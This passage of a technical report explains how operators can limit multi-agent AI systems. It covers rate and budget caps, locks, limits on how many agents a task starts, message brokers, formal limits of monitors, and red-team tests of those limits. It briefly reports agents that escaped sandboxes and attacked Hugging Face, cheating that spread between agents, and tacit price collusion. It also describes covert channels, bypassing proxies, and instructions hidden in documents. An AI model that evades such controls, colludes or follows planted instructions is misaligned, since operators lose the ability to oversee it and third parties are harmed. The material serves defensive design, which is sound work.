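Slowing a command can also change its result. For example, an agent trying to speed up an algorithm may discard its best version if another agent's burst slows the machine while that version is being timed. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of commands that finished within 10 percent of their time on an uncrowded machine, excluding commands shorter than a second.

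For AgentCgroup, this share was between 52 and 84 percent across six combinations of model and benchmark, 9–42 percent below TideSand's. However, Li and colleagues tested their own port of AgentCgroup, which could not create a separate group for each command and ran as a control loop in a background program. The result is therefore better evidence against slowing commands in general than against AgentCgroup as Zheng and colleagues designed it.

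TideSand lets a command start only when the machine has room for it. The agent contacts its model through a proxy, and if the model's reply contains a heavy command, the proxy holds the reply back. To the agent, this looks like a slow model. The proxy releases the reply when

*U* + *P* + *r* ≤ 0.7 × *C*

where *C* is the number of processor cores, *U* is the measured use, *r* is the command's predicted need, and *P* is capacity promised to recently released commands that the measurements do not show yet. A similar rule covers memory traffic. On the 56 cores in the test, the limit is 39.2. If 30 cores are busy and two commands arrive that need 8 each, the first brings the total to 38 and starts. The second would bring it to 46 and has to wait. Without *P*, both would start, because each would fit into the same apparently free capacity.

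TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as a system that reserved every agent's full allocation, with similar timing accuracy. The benefit was clearest when agents were tuning algorithms. Li and colleagues re-scored the same finished solutions under each system. When the machine accepted agents until it was busy, the scores were off by an average of 77 percent and varied widely, compared with 4 percent under TideSand.

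### Limiting the rate of calls

A service that many agents call needs a limit on calls per second. The usual mechanism is a token bucket, in which each token is permission for one call. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second. Each call removes one token, and the service refuses or delays calls when the bucket is empty.

At the start of any period of *t* seconds, the bucket holds at most *b* tokens. During the period it gains at most *rt* more. Since every call uses a token,

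calls in *t* seconds ≤ *b* + *rt*

The bucket size *b* thus allows a short burst, and *r* sets the long-run rate.

Agents can overload a shared service even when each stays within its own limit. Suppose 20 agents share a service that handles 60 calls per second, and each agent has its own bucket with *b* = 50 and *r* = 5. In ten seconds, each agent can make 50 + 5 × 10 = 100 calls, so all 20 can make 2,000, but the service can handle only 600.

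Lowering *r* to 3 cuts the long-run total to 60 calls per second, but the 20 agents can still start by making 50 calls each, or 1,000 calls at once. Those calls take the service almost 17 seconds to process, and the backlog never clears if each agent continues at 3 calls per second.

The service also needs a cap on total calls. A shared bucket with a size of 50 and a rate of 55 per second allows at most 50 + 550 = 600 calls in ten seconds. The backlog never exceeds about 50 calls, and the service can clear it with its spare capacity of 5 calls per second. Individual buckets are still useful for preventing one agent from repeatedly emptying the shared one, but they should be smaller. With *b* = 5, ten agents would have to burst together to empty the shared bucket at once.

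All copies of the service have to share one count. If four servers each keep their own bucket with these settings, the agents can make up to 2,400 calls in ten seconds. Calls that require more work may also need to use several tokens, since a limit that counts a one-line lookup the same as a search of the whole database does little to protect it.

### Reserving money before spending it

An agent can stay within the rate limit above and still spend $4,320 a day by making 5 calls per second at one cent each. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with no budget and no rule for stopping, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Nobody noticed until a bill for $47,000 arrived.

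*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of such overspending from 21 open-source projects. Khan chose the projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. Repeated retries were the most frequent mechanism in the wider catalog, which also includes missing features and feature requests. Another recurring pattern was several agents spending from the same budget at once.

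Agents can overspend a shared budget even when each one checks the balance first. Suppose a team has spent $90 of its $100 budget, and five agents are each about to take an action that costs $8. Each sees $10 left and goes ahead, so together they spend $40 and bring the total to $130. This happens because every agent checks the balance before any of them has recorded its spending.

The solution is to reserve the money before the agent acts. The budget service checks the balance and sets the amount aside in one atomic operation, so no other request can come between the two steps. It refuses any request that exceeds the available balance.

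| | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the requests | $90 | $0 | $10 |
| First agent reserves $8 | $90 | $8 | $2 |
| Other four each request $8 and get a refusal | $90 | $8 | $2 |
| First agent's action costs only $6.50 | $96.50 | $0 | $3.50 |

Khan reproduced the error with three agents and a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent made one call that cost 23 units. With an unprotected counter, the agents spent a total of 69 units in each of the 30 runs. With atomic reservation, they never exceeded the cap. The model's settings made the runs almost identical, so together they amount to one clear demonstration.

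#### How much to reserve

The price of a model call depends on the length of the reply, which is unknown in advance. The operator can reserve the cost of the prompt plus the cost of the longest reply the call allows. If the prompt costs 4 cents and the longest reply another 4, the operator reserves 8 cents. If a short reply brings the actual cost to 4.5 cents, the operator releases the remaining 3.5 cents.

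High estimates block calls that the budget could have covered. Khan's system estimated 31 units for each 23-unit call, so only one of the three agents could run under the cap, although 60 units would have covered two. Dividing the 60 units equally in advance gave each agent 20, less than the estimate, so none ran.

Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact count of the prompt's length brings the estimate close to the actual cost but adds about one to two seconds per call. For models that reason before answering, the estimate may be too low, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on reply length does not cover. The operator then also has to limit the reasoning through the provider's settings.

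When a connection fails, the budget service sometimes cannot determine whether the call went through. In that case, *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement. It releases the money only if it can confirm that the call never started, because releasing it in doubtful cases would let an agent with an unreliable connection overspend.

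Many existing tools do not reserve budget before a call. Khan tested five on a task that kept retrying, with a cap of two cents, and all five overspent in every run. Three limit the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost. In a second test with a smaller cap, tools of this kind spent up to roughly 14 times the limit. The other two track spending but check it only after each call, so they allow one call too many. The extra call is a large error with a cap of a few cents, but it would usually be trivial with a cap of $100, unless many agents make it at the same time.

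AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking budgets before each call and outside the agent's own loop, with separate limits for each reasoning cycle, task and day. The task limit stops a single runaway agent early, but many modest tasks can still add up to a large bill, which the daily limit is meant to prevent.

### Passing a budget down to other agents

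An agent that delegates work also has to pass on some of its budget. Agent Contracts, Ye and Tan's framework, attaches a contract to every agent. The contract specifies the input, the required output, the permitted tools, the resources, the time allowed, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. When an agent with budget *B* delegates to others with budgets *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the framework enforces a conservation rule:

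*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

An agent that delegates work must fund the new agents from its own budget. The same rule applies when those agents delegate, so total spending never exceeds the original budget, however many generations of agents there are. Suppose the parent has $100 and keeps $10 in reserve. If it expects the costs of three jobs to be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, it can give them $45, $30 and $15. If the first agent finishes after spending $25, its remaining $20 goes back to the reserve, which then has $30 for whichever job runs over budget. The rule limits only spending, so the number of agents needs a separate cap.

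The budget arithmetic must also be mandatory. *Concordat* (2026), a library for building agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's so that the two can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative allowances, which increased the parent's budget when subtracted. The library now rejects them.

Ye and Tan ran four experiments:

| Task | Comparison | Result with contracts |
|---|---|---|
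| 70 programming problems, with one agent coding and one reviewing | At most 3 rounds and 50,000 tokens, or up to 6 rounds with no token cap | 3,461 tokens on average instead of 34,606; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
| 50 research reports by three agents in sequence | Fixed allocations and caps on web searches, or no limits | Allocations never exceeded the parent's budget |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three contracts with different reasoning effort and time limits | 70%, 76% and 86% solved, rising with effort |
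| 24 crisis messages | A quality target and a cap on rounds, or neither | 23% fewer tokens; no significant difference in quality |

The 90 percent saving on programming is weak evidence for the cap, because the agents with contracts also received reminders of their remaining budget and had half as many rounds. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the cap from that of the prompt. Even the unlimited agents used fewer than 50,000 tokens on average, so the token cap could have directly affected only unusually long runs, which is where a cap is most useful. The agents with contracts solved five fewer problems out of 70, which could be due to chance.

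The drawback of tight caps is clearer in the puzzle results. Under the strictest contract, 26 percent of attempts reached the 30-second time limit, and these timeouts could account for most of the failures.

In the research experiment, one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before Ye and Tan's monitor stopped it. The monitor checks the total between calls, so it cannot prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget. The conservation rule still held because it applies only to what the parent hands out. To guarantee that usage also stays within the budget, the system has to reserve the maximum each call could use, as in Khan's method.

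### Dividing scarce capacity

A cap on total calls protects the service but doesn't determine who gets to use it. Suppose four agents together want to make 100 calls per second, and the service can handle 60. A call is worth 4 credits to agent A's principal, 1 to B's, 3 to C's and 2 to D's. The table compares four ways of dividing the calls.

| | Wants | Equal shares | Max-min fairness | Priority to D, then C, B, A | Price of 2 credits |
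|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Calls used | 100 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Value in credits | | 110 | 135 | 130 | 160 |

With *equal shares*, every agent may make 15 calls. Agent A needs only 5, so its other 10 go unused while C and D wait.

*Max-min fairness* raises every agent's share at the same pace until some agents have enough, then divides the rest among the others. A stops at 5 calls and B at 15, which leaves 40 for C and D to split. No agent can then get more without taking calls from an agent that has the same or less. Control groups share processor time in much the same way. According to Heo, each group has a weight, and the kernel divides the time among the groups that can use it at that moment, in proportion to their weights. An operator who wants one agent to get twice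 as much time as another can give it twice the weight.

*Priorities* suit work that cannot wait. If D is answering customers, it should probably have its 50 calls. But A then gets nothing while D and C are busy, even though it needs only 5 calls. Guaranteeing every agent a small minimum solves this. The operator should also assign the priorities, because if agents can label their own work as urgent, the limit is only cooperative.

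*Prices* allocate the calls to the agents that value them most. The service raises the price until demand falls to 60 calls. At 2 credits, B drops out, A and C buy all they want, and D, which values a call at exactly 2 credits, takes the remaining 25. The total value is the highest of the four methods, but only if the agents bid what the calls are really worth to them. An agent with unlimited credits has no reason to limit its bids, so every bidder needs a firm budget. A principal with a larger budget can also outbid others whose work is more important.

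For an operator's own agents, weighted max-min fairness is a sensible default because nobody has to estimate the value of a call. It should divide capacity between tasks or principals rather than individual agents, because otherwise an agent could double its share by starting a copy of itself.

Lending out unused capacity works best for resources the system can take back immediately. The kernel can give processor time to another agent a moment later, but borrowed memory may still hold the borrower's data when the owner needs it. Linux therefore also offers `memory.low`, which sets an amount of protected memory for a group. As long as the group's usage stays below that amount, the kernel tries to take memory from unprotected groups first.

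### Stopping, slowing or freezing

An operator also has to decide what happens when an agent reaches its cap. Stopping the agent frees its memory and prevents further spending, but it can waste all the agent's work. In Zheng and colleagues' measurements, starting the container and the agent took 31–48 percent of the total time for a task. A restarted agent has to repeat that step, and it may take a different approach and not reach the same solution.

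Checkpoints reduce this loss. TideSand saves the files and running programs of selected agents before a heavy command. If the machine becomes overloaded, it stops the agent, then later restores the saved state and reruns the command. It reran fewer than 0.5 percent of commands, and checkpoints and repeated work together added less than 2 percent to processor use. But restoring a checkpoint does not undo effects outside the sandbox. If a command had already sent a payment, rerunning it could send another, so such commands need protection against duplicates or should not restart automatically.

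Slowing an agent preserves its work and suits a temporary spike in load. But a slowed agent holds memory and database connections for longer, and its commands may time out, leading it to retry them and add to the load. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85 percent of tasks with one model and 97 percent with the other.

Freezing an agent stops its processor use and new calls almost immediately, and the agent can continue later from the same point. This works well when money runs out, since a frozen agent costs little while a person decides what to do. It helps less when memory is short, because a frozen process keeps its memory unless the kernel moves it to disk. An agent frozen in the middle of a database update may block every other agent that needs the same records, so the harness should let the update finish or cancel it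 before freezing the agent.

AWS suggests slowing agents when overall use is high and cutting off individual sessions that have run away. But it is hard to tell a runaway agent from one that is nearly done. Suppose an agent has spent $9.50 of its $10 and needs another dollar to finish. Stopping it and starting again would cost about another $10.50, so raising the cap by 50 cents is better. But an agent stuck in a loop can also report that it needs only one more dollar every time it reaches the cap. Before granting an extension, the operator should look for evidence of progress beyond the agent's own claims, such as more tests passing than an hour ago. The operator should also set the maximum extension in advance.

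## Limiting how agents communicate, delegate and multiply

Agents can stay within their resource limits and still ruin each other's work. If two coding agents edit the same file at the same time, each may save a correct version, but the later save overwrites the earlier one. The simplest coordination limit makes them take turns editing the file.

### Taking turns with shared data

A lock gives one program at a time the right to change a file or record. Linux file locks are advisory, meaning the kernel tracks who holds a lock but does not stop other programs from writing to the file. The Linux manual's *fcntl_locking(2)* describes them as useful "only between cooperating processes". An advisory lock is therefore a cooperative limit, and an agent can bypass it by editing the file with an ordinary shell command that does not request the lock.

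Linux also used to offer mandatory locks, which made the kernel hold back any read or write that conflicted with another program's lock. Kernel developers removed them in version 5.15. Layton (2021), in *[PATCH v3 2/2] fs*, explained that several Linux distributions had already switched the feature off, and that he had heard of only one resulting problem, from someone who was not using the locks. The documentation he deleted described serious defects. The kernel checked for a lock only once, at the start of a write, so a second program could obtain the lock after the check and then see the data change. Even an administrator could not directly override a lock, so a runaway program could block a crucial file for everyone.

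The unreliability came from separating the check from the write, the same flaw that lets several agents overspend a shared budget. Mandatory limits can avoid this flaw if the operator puts the shared data behind a database that checks and writes in one atomic step, and gives the agents no other route to it.

Locks can also bring agents to a standstill. If agent A holds the customer file and waits for the price list, while agent B holds the price list and waits for the customer file, neither can continue. For one type of lock, Linux looks for such circles and refuses one of the requests. According to its manual, however, the search misses circles longer than ten steps and sometimes reports one that does not exist. Making every agent request locks in the same order prevents the problem. Otherwise, locks need an expiry time so that a stuck agent cannot hold one forever.

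#### A lock that expires too early

Expiry creates a new problem, which Kleppmann (2016) describes for ordinary programs. With agents, it could happen like this:

1. Agent A obtains a 60-second lock on a contract. The lock service gives it the number 33. A reads the contract and starts to draft a change.
2. A stalls for three minutes because its model provider is slow. The lock expires.
3. Agent B obtains the lock with the number 34, adds a clause and saves the contract. The store, which is the service that holds the file, records 34 as the highest number it has seen.
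4. A resumes and tries to save its own version, which lacks B's clause. The request carries the number 33, so the store refuses it.

These numbers are called fencing tokens. Without them, A would erase B's clause, even though the lock service worked correctly and neither agent meant to break a rule. Checking the time before saving would not prevent this, because A may stall between the check and the save. Agents probably stall more often than ordinary programs, since they wait for models, rate limits and human approval. The network can also delay the request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which network data was delayed for about 90 seconds.

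The store has to check the number because it is the only component that every write must pass through. Kleppmann recommends sending the number with every access, including reads. Suppose A resumes after B has read the contract but before B has saved it. If only writes carry numbers, the store has not yet received 34, so it accepts A's version, which B then overwrites. Sending 34 with B's read lets the store reject A's write, numbered 33, as out of date.

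Kleppmann's design protects against delays but assumes that programs send the numbers they were given. An agent that could choose its own number might send 1,000 and shut out every other agent until the lock service reached that number. So the harness should attach the number, or the lock service should sign it.

A simple lock without numbers is enough when its failure would only waste a little effort, such as when two agents occasionally summarise the same document.

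### Limiting how many agents a task can start

A cap on how many agents each agent may start still allows rapid growth, as the example with 780 sub-agents showed. Counting the first agent, a cap of *c* children per agent and a depth of *d* generations allow

(*c*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*c* − 1)

agents, or 781 for five children and four generations. Small changes matter a great deal. One more generation raises the total to 3,906, while lowering the cap from five to three reduces it from 781 to 121.

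A cap per agent is also too strict in some cases. An agent searching 12 archives at once needs 12 helpers. With a cap of five, it cannot start them all directly, although 13 agents would be harmless. A limit of 50 agents for the whole task allows the 12 helpers and still stops runaway growth.

Software outside the agents enforces the total by keeping a counter for each task. It has to check and update the counter in one atomic step, as with a shared budget. Every new agent inherits its parent's task number, and no agent may open a new task, because that would give it a fresh counter.

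The operator needs to count both the agents now running and all those ever started. Suppose a task may run 20 agents at once, and each works for a minute and then starts a replacement. The task never exceeds its limit, but it starts 28,800 agents a day unless the operator also caps the total number started.

One branch of the task can also take all the places before the others begin. The parent agent can prevent this by dividing the places among its children, as it would a budget.

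#### Who may start an agent

A harness can count only the agents it starts. An agent with a command line could write a short script that calls a model in a loop, and this script would be a new agent that the harness would not count. The operator therefore has to control access to models. If every model call must go through a proxy that accepts only registered agents, the script gets no replies. An agent with its own provider key and an open internet connection can bypass the proxy.

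*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes that the owner decide whether to activate a new agent. In this design, agents can suggest improved versions of themselves, but a separate system controls permissions, credentials, spending and shutdown. That system runs under a different administrative account, and the agents cannot change it. It refuses a request if a rule is missing or a credential has expired. Changes that expand an agent's authority need the owner's approval, but changes that reduce it can take effect at once. Yang has not reported an implementation, so the proposal provides no evidence of how often owners would need to intervene or how carefully they would decide.

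Asking a person to approve every helper agent would be impractical for a task that starts dozens. A reasonable compromise is to let agents start helpers from a few approved templates, up to a set total, and to require a person's approval for any other kind.

#### What a new agent inherits

A child agent should inherit its parent's communication restrictions along with its sandbox, budget and permissions. Otherwise, a parent that is barred from contacting a payment agent could ask its child to pass on a message.

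In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) wrote that if a program is confined to prevent it from revealing its user's data, any program it calls must also be confined unless the user trusts it. The exception matters for agents because they constantly call shared tools. Two agents with no direct link can communicate through a search service that keeps a history of queries and shows it to other agents, so the operator has to either trust the service not to do this or confine it too.

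Child agents should also stop when the task stops. If the operator ends only the parent, its child agents may continue to spend money and send messages even though no agent is left to use their results. If every agent has a task number, the operator can find and stop them all together.

### Controlling messages

#### A broker, a list of pairs and a schema

A broker is a program that receives every message between agents and decides whether to deliver it. Suppose one agent prepares invoices, a second checks them and a third pays them. A message from the preparer to the checker could go through these steps:

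1. The preparer calls a tool for sending messages. Its sandbox has no direct connection to other agents, so this is the only way to reach them.
2. The broker identifies the sender from the credential on the connection. It ignores any name in the message itself, because the model can write whatever name it likes.
3. The broker looks for "preparer to checker" in its list of permitted pairs. The list does not contain "preparer to payer", so it would refuse that message.
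4. The broker compares the message with a schema, a fixed description of the fields a message may contain. This one allows an invoice number, an amount and one of three statuses: new, corrected or withdrawn.
5. The broker records the message and adds it to the checker's queue, unless the preparer has already reached its limit on messages.

The list is only as reliable as the agents' sandboxes, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped theirs. The list also blocks only direct contact, so the payer still reads the preparer's comments if the checker copies them into its own message. A stricter schema prevents this. For example, the checker could send only an invoice number and "approved", and the payer could get the amount and account number from the accounting system.

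A free-text field weakens the schema considerably, because a supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice, the preparer could copy it into a comment, and the checker might follow it. A field with three possible values can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, which is too little for an instruction that the recipient does not already expect.

The number of possible communication links grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents have 10 × 9 = 90 one-way links, too many for most people to review carefully. If nine of them communicate only through the tenth, a coordinator, there are only 18 links, but a confused or manipulated coordinator can then mislead all nine.

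This kind of broker depends on one organisation controlling every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. When several organisations run the agents, none can impose a broker on the others, so they have to agree on one.

#### Separate storage, and what it cannot separate

Routing messages through a broker does little to limit communication between agents if they also share a folder. Each agent should have its own storage, including long-term memory. When one agent needs another's result, a service can check the file and provide a read-only copy.

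Even this does not isolate the agents completely. Lampson showed that a program can pass on information through anything it can change and another program can observe, even if nobody designed it for communication. He doubted that anyone could rigorously list all such channels in even a moderately complex system. Forbidding the program to call any other program, including the operating system, would close them, but Lampson considered this quite impractical because ordinary programs depend on the operating system for almost everything.

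Every shared resource fits Lampson's description, since one agent's use of it affects what the others find. An operator who shares a machine or an account among agents therefore has to accept that they may be able to communicate. Lampson suggests limiting how much information a channel can carry when closing it is impractical. Separate storage and strict schemas usually protect well enough against careless agents and copied instructions. If two agents must not communicate even when they try to, they should run on separate machines with separate accounts and no common services, and a person should review anything that passes between them.

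### Which coordination rules a monitor can enforce

The broker is a monitor, a program that watches other programs and stops them before they break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce.

Let σ be one run of the system, meaning the sequence of steps it takes, and let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

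- *It judges each run separately.* There is a test *p* such that a system follows the rule exactly when *p*(σ) is true of every run σ.
- *Later steps cannot repair a breach.* If the first steps of a run fail the test, every continuation fails too. The monitor has to decide now and does not know what will happen next.
- *Every breach shows after finitely many steps.* If *p*(σ) is false, then *p*(σ[..*i*]) is already false for some *i*.

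Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. "A never messages B" is a safety property because the breach is a single step that the monitor can recognise and stop. "A sends nothing after reading a confidential file" is also a safety property, and to enforce it the monitor only has to remember whether A has read such a file.

The requirement "B eventually answers every request from A" is not a safety property. B might still answer no matter how long A has waited, so a breach is never certain.

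The rule "B does not influence what A does" fails for a different reason. Suppose B praises a supplier and A then orders paper from it, and both actions are allowed. Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the praise made a difference, because that depends on what A would have ordered in a run without it.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping agents? |
|---|---|
| A never messages B | Yes, by blocking the message |
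| A sends nothing after reading a confidential file | Yes, with a record of what A has read |
| A task starts at most 50 agents | Yes, with a counter |
| B eventually answers A | No, because B might still answer later |
| B answers A within ten seconds | No, because the monitor cannot stop time |
| B does not influence A | No, because this requires a comparison of runs |

Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The monitor must also be able to stop the agent, the agent must be unable to tamper with the monitor, and the rule must define the forbidden step correctly. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition has to include all of them. A monitor can enforce "A never messages B" if a message means a request to the broker, but that is a different and much weaker rule than "No information ever passes from A to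 B."

Monitors combine well. If the broker enforces one safety property and the file server enforces another, the system satisfies both, and neither monitor needs information about the other.

#### Actions that a monitor can see but not prevent

The ten-second rule is a safety property because any violation can be seen at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot enforce it. Schneider noticed this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to account for it by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

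One of the paper's examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can enforce the rule by blocking the logins. Another example requires the system to deliver every request within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because a missed deadline leaves it no action to block. Similarly, a broker can't make B answer in time, but it can cancel A's request after ten seconds so that A can continue.

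#### Actions that nobody can undo

Besides stopping a program, some monitors can hold back an action and release it later, which lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that monitors lose this extra power when they must allow or block each action immediately and nobody can undo it.

A rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can hold payments waits for the confirmation before releasing them. One that must decide immediately can err either way, by allowing a payment that nobody ever confirms or by blocking one that somebody would have confirmed. The operator can avoid the problem by changing the rule to "no payment without prior confirmation", which is a safety property.

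Ray also considers rules that depend on meaning, such as "never email personal data to someone who is not on the approved list". A fallible judge, often another language model, has to recognise personal data. For a fixed set of proposed actions, the judge's information limits how well it can avoid both blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones, and adding software around the judge cannot overcome that limit without new information. Tests on recordings of past actions may also mislead, because an agent can act differently after a refusal.

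#### Rules that compare runs

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, proved the stronger result that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every breach of a rule that compares runs. They proved it for a single agent whose output must not depend on certain private information, but the argument also works if the forbidden influence is another agent.

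For "B does not influence A", the rule on a set of runs *S* would be:

for all *t*, *t*′ in *S*: if A's other inputs are the same in *t* and *t*′, then A's actions are the same.

If *S* contains only one run, then *t* and *t*′ are the same run, and the condition is always true. Any single run could therefore come from an innocent system, so a monitor that raises an alarm after seeing only one run will be wrong about at least one innocent system, however intelligent the monitor is.

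Pandey and colleagues illustrated this with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user had an ordinary meeting and the assistant offered slot 10. In the other, the meeting was a confidential interview and the assistant offered slot 11. Both slots were free in both runs. Nine language models each checked every step in 30 trials. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked a step in three trials, about as often as it did on a harmless example. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials, and the other detected it in 17.

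An operator can sometimes prevent B from influencing A by enforcing a stricter rule that no data from B may reach A by any route. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking each such transfer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems (2026)* describes FORGE, a system that tracks which events depend on which others, even across several agents. Rules of this kind could keep a supplier's text away from the payment agent no matter how many other agents had handled it. However, they also block harmless transfers and cover only the dependencies that the system records.

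When A needs some information from B, the operator can instead test for unwanted influence offline by running A with and without B's messages. This takes many runs because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose A picks one supplier 50 percent of the time without B's messages and 60 percent of the time with them. The operator needs nearly 400 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

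Many harmful combinations occur within a single run, where a better monitor helps. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the agent disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose reduced this to 20. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures reduced it to zero and blocked none of the 120 control runs.

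Longer lists of rules need checking too, because rules that are sensible individually can leave a gap when combined. *Tether (2026)* describes a test policy with 24 rules plus many lists and exceptions. It uses a language model to write a proof that the policy can never lead to a specified bad state, such as secret data reaching the agent, or to look for a sequence of steps that leads to that state. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the language model cannot make a faulty policy pass. The proof still depends on the monitor detecting every relevant action.

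### Coordination without messages

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages by reacting to what they observe, which economists call tacit coordination. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review earlier research in which simple learning programs, each setting its own prices, arrived at higher prices than competition would produce, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

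The logic that helps agents preserve a shared resource also helps them keep prices high. Suppose two agents sell the same product at a price of 100 minus the total quantity they offer, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each agent maximises its own profit given the other's quantity, both offer 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If both hold back to 22.5 units, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.50. Either could then earn about 1,139 for one round by offering 33.75 units. But if the other responds by offering 30 units in every later round, holding back pays better as long as agents value profit in the next round at least 53 percent as much as profit in the current one.

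A message broker has nothing to block here. The operator of the market has three other options.

Changing the market can make coordination harder. According to research reviewed by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, how long high prices last depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe. If the market publishes only the price, once a week, an agent will take longer to notice that another has increased its quantity. With several sellers, it will also find it harder to tell which one did. But hiding this information also hurts honest sellers, who use it to plan, and buyers, who use it to compare offers. A price ceiling is a stronger measure, because a ceiling of 45 makes a price of 55 impossible whatever the agents do.

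*Monitoring outcomes* means comparing the market with what competition should produce. In this example, a price of 55 instead of 40 looks suspicious, but two competing agents would also offer 22.5 units each at that price if their cost per unit rose from 10 to 32.50. The monitor needs reliable cost data to distinguish the two cases. The same problem affects the price ceiling, which at 45 would force honest sellers with higher costs to cut their margins or leave the market.

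*Penalties* can remove the profit from coordination. Each agent gains 112.50 per round by holding back, so if the monitor detects this in one round out of four, the fine has to exceed 450. In the Cournot experiment, penalties sharply reduced severe collusion but did not eliminate it. A monitor that sees only outcomes will also sometimes fine innocent agents that responded independently to the same conditions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that some patterns that look like collusion may come from learning programs that have not tried enough alternatives. A warning or an investigation is therefore a better response to a first suspicious result than a large fine.

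If an operator's own agents set prices, a simpler option is to have the agents only recommend prices and let a person or a fixed formula make the final decision.

### How much separation is worth its cost

Separating agents also prevents useful cooperation. In the energy experiment, four agents that could not communicate drained a reserve they could have preserved. In Vaid's programming experiments, cheating spread from one agent to another through a shared record, but a warning in the team chat reduced it. A taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues, cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem, so no monitor can simply block the collusion and allow the cooperation.

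Separation is most valuable when one agent checks another. Suppose the preparer gets 10 percent of invoices wrong, and the checker, working independently, misses 10 percent of those errors. Then 1 percent of all invoices reach the payer with errors. If the checker accepts whatever explanation the preparer offers, the figure could approach 10 percent. The checker should therefore judge each invoice against the original documents before it sees any comments from the preparer. Using the same model for both roles may undo part of this benefit, since the two agents could make the same mistakes even without communicating.

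Agents that search different archives for the same report gain much less from separation. If they cannot see each other's results, they may repeat each other's searches, and one may never learn that another has found an error in a source. A shared, append-only list of findings, in which the broker records each entry's author, allows most of this cooperation and prevents one agent from rewriting another's results.

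Strict schemas also fail when something unexpected happens. If a supplier has changed its name, the checker may have no field for explaining this and may keep rejecting the same invoice. The schema should include a way to send the case to a person, who can read the checker's free-text explanation without the payment agent receiving it.

An operator can start with the links the task clearly needs and use the broker's record of refused messages to decide whether to add more. If the broker refuses 40 messages a day from the checker to the preparer, the checker may need a way to request corrections. Or it may be stuck in a loop or following an instruction it found in an invoice, so someone should read a sample of the refused messages before opening the link.

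## Testing the limits and responding when they fail

To find out whether a limit works, an operator has to try to break it by every route the agents could take. A message broker's log can look reassuring even when the limit fails, because it lists the messages the broker refused but not those that reached their recipients by another route.

### Breaking a limit on purpose

The test begins with a list of routes. Suppose a coding agent must not read the company's payroll files. It might still reach their contents through:

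- the harness's file-reading tool
- a shell command, or a script that the agent writes and runs
- a sub-agent
- a tool server that runs under a different account
- last night's backup on a shared drive
- a search index that stores the text of company documents

The operator puts a decoy file in the payroll folder, with the same permissions as the real files and a phrase that occurs nowhere else. After the next backup and index update, a script searches for the phrase by each route. If any attempt succeeds, the operator has found a gap in the limit without exposing real payroll data. Tests of other limits need other harmless targets, such as a blocked website that the operator owns or a one-cent payment to the company's own account.

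The script should send its requests through the harness with the agent's credentials. Asking the agent to open the file is a worse test because the model may decline, and the limit would then appear to hold even though the file server might have returned the file.

A request can also fail for a reason other than the limit being tested. If the proxy has crashed, it blocks every website, including the forbidden one, so the test appears to pass. Testers should therefore pair each forbidden request with a permitted one that takes the same route, and check that the permitted one succeeds.

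Counters need a different test, because they may work when requests arrive one at a time but fail when many arrive together. The operator can give a test account a cap of five calls and send 20 at once. Exactly five should get through. If the service runs on four servers and one has an outdated configuration, a request sent to a random server has a one-in-four chance of reaching the faulty one. Sending eleven such requests raises the chance that at least one reaches it to about 96 percent, but testing every server directly is easier.

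*Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide from Convective, a consultancy that builds such systems, recommends running these attempts after every change, because a tool update can disable a previously working rule without warning. The vendor may also change the limits. On 22 October 2026, features of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot that a company had not configured began to follow the company's global default policy. Because limits may change without any action by the operator, the tests should also run on a schedule.

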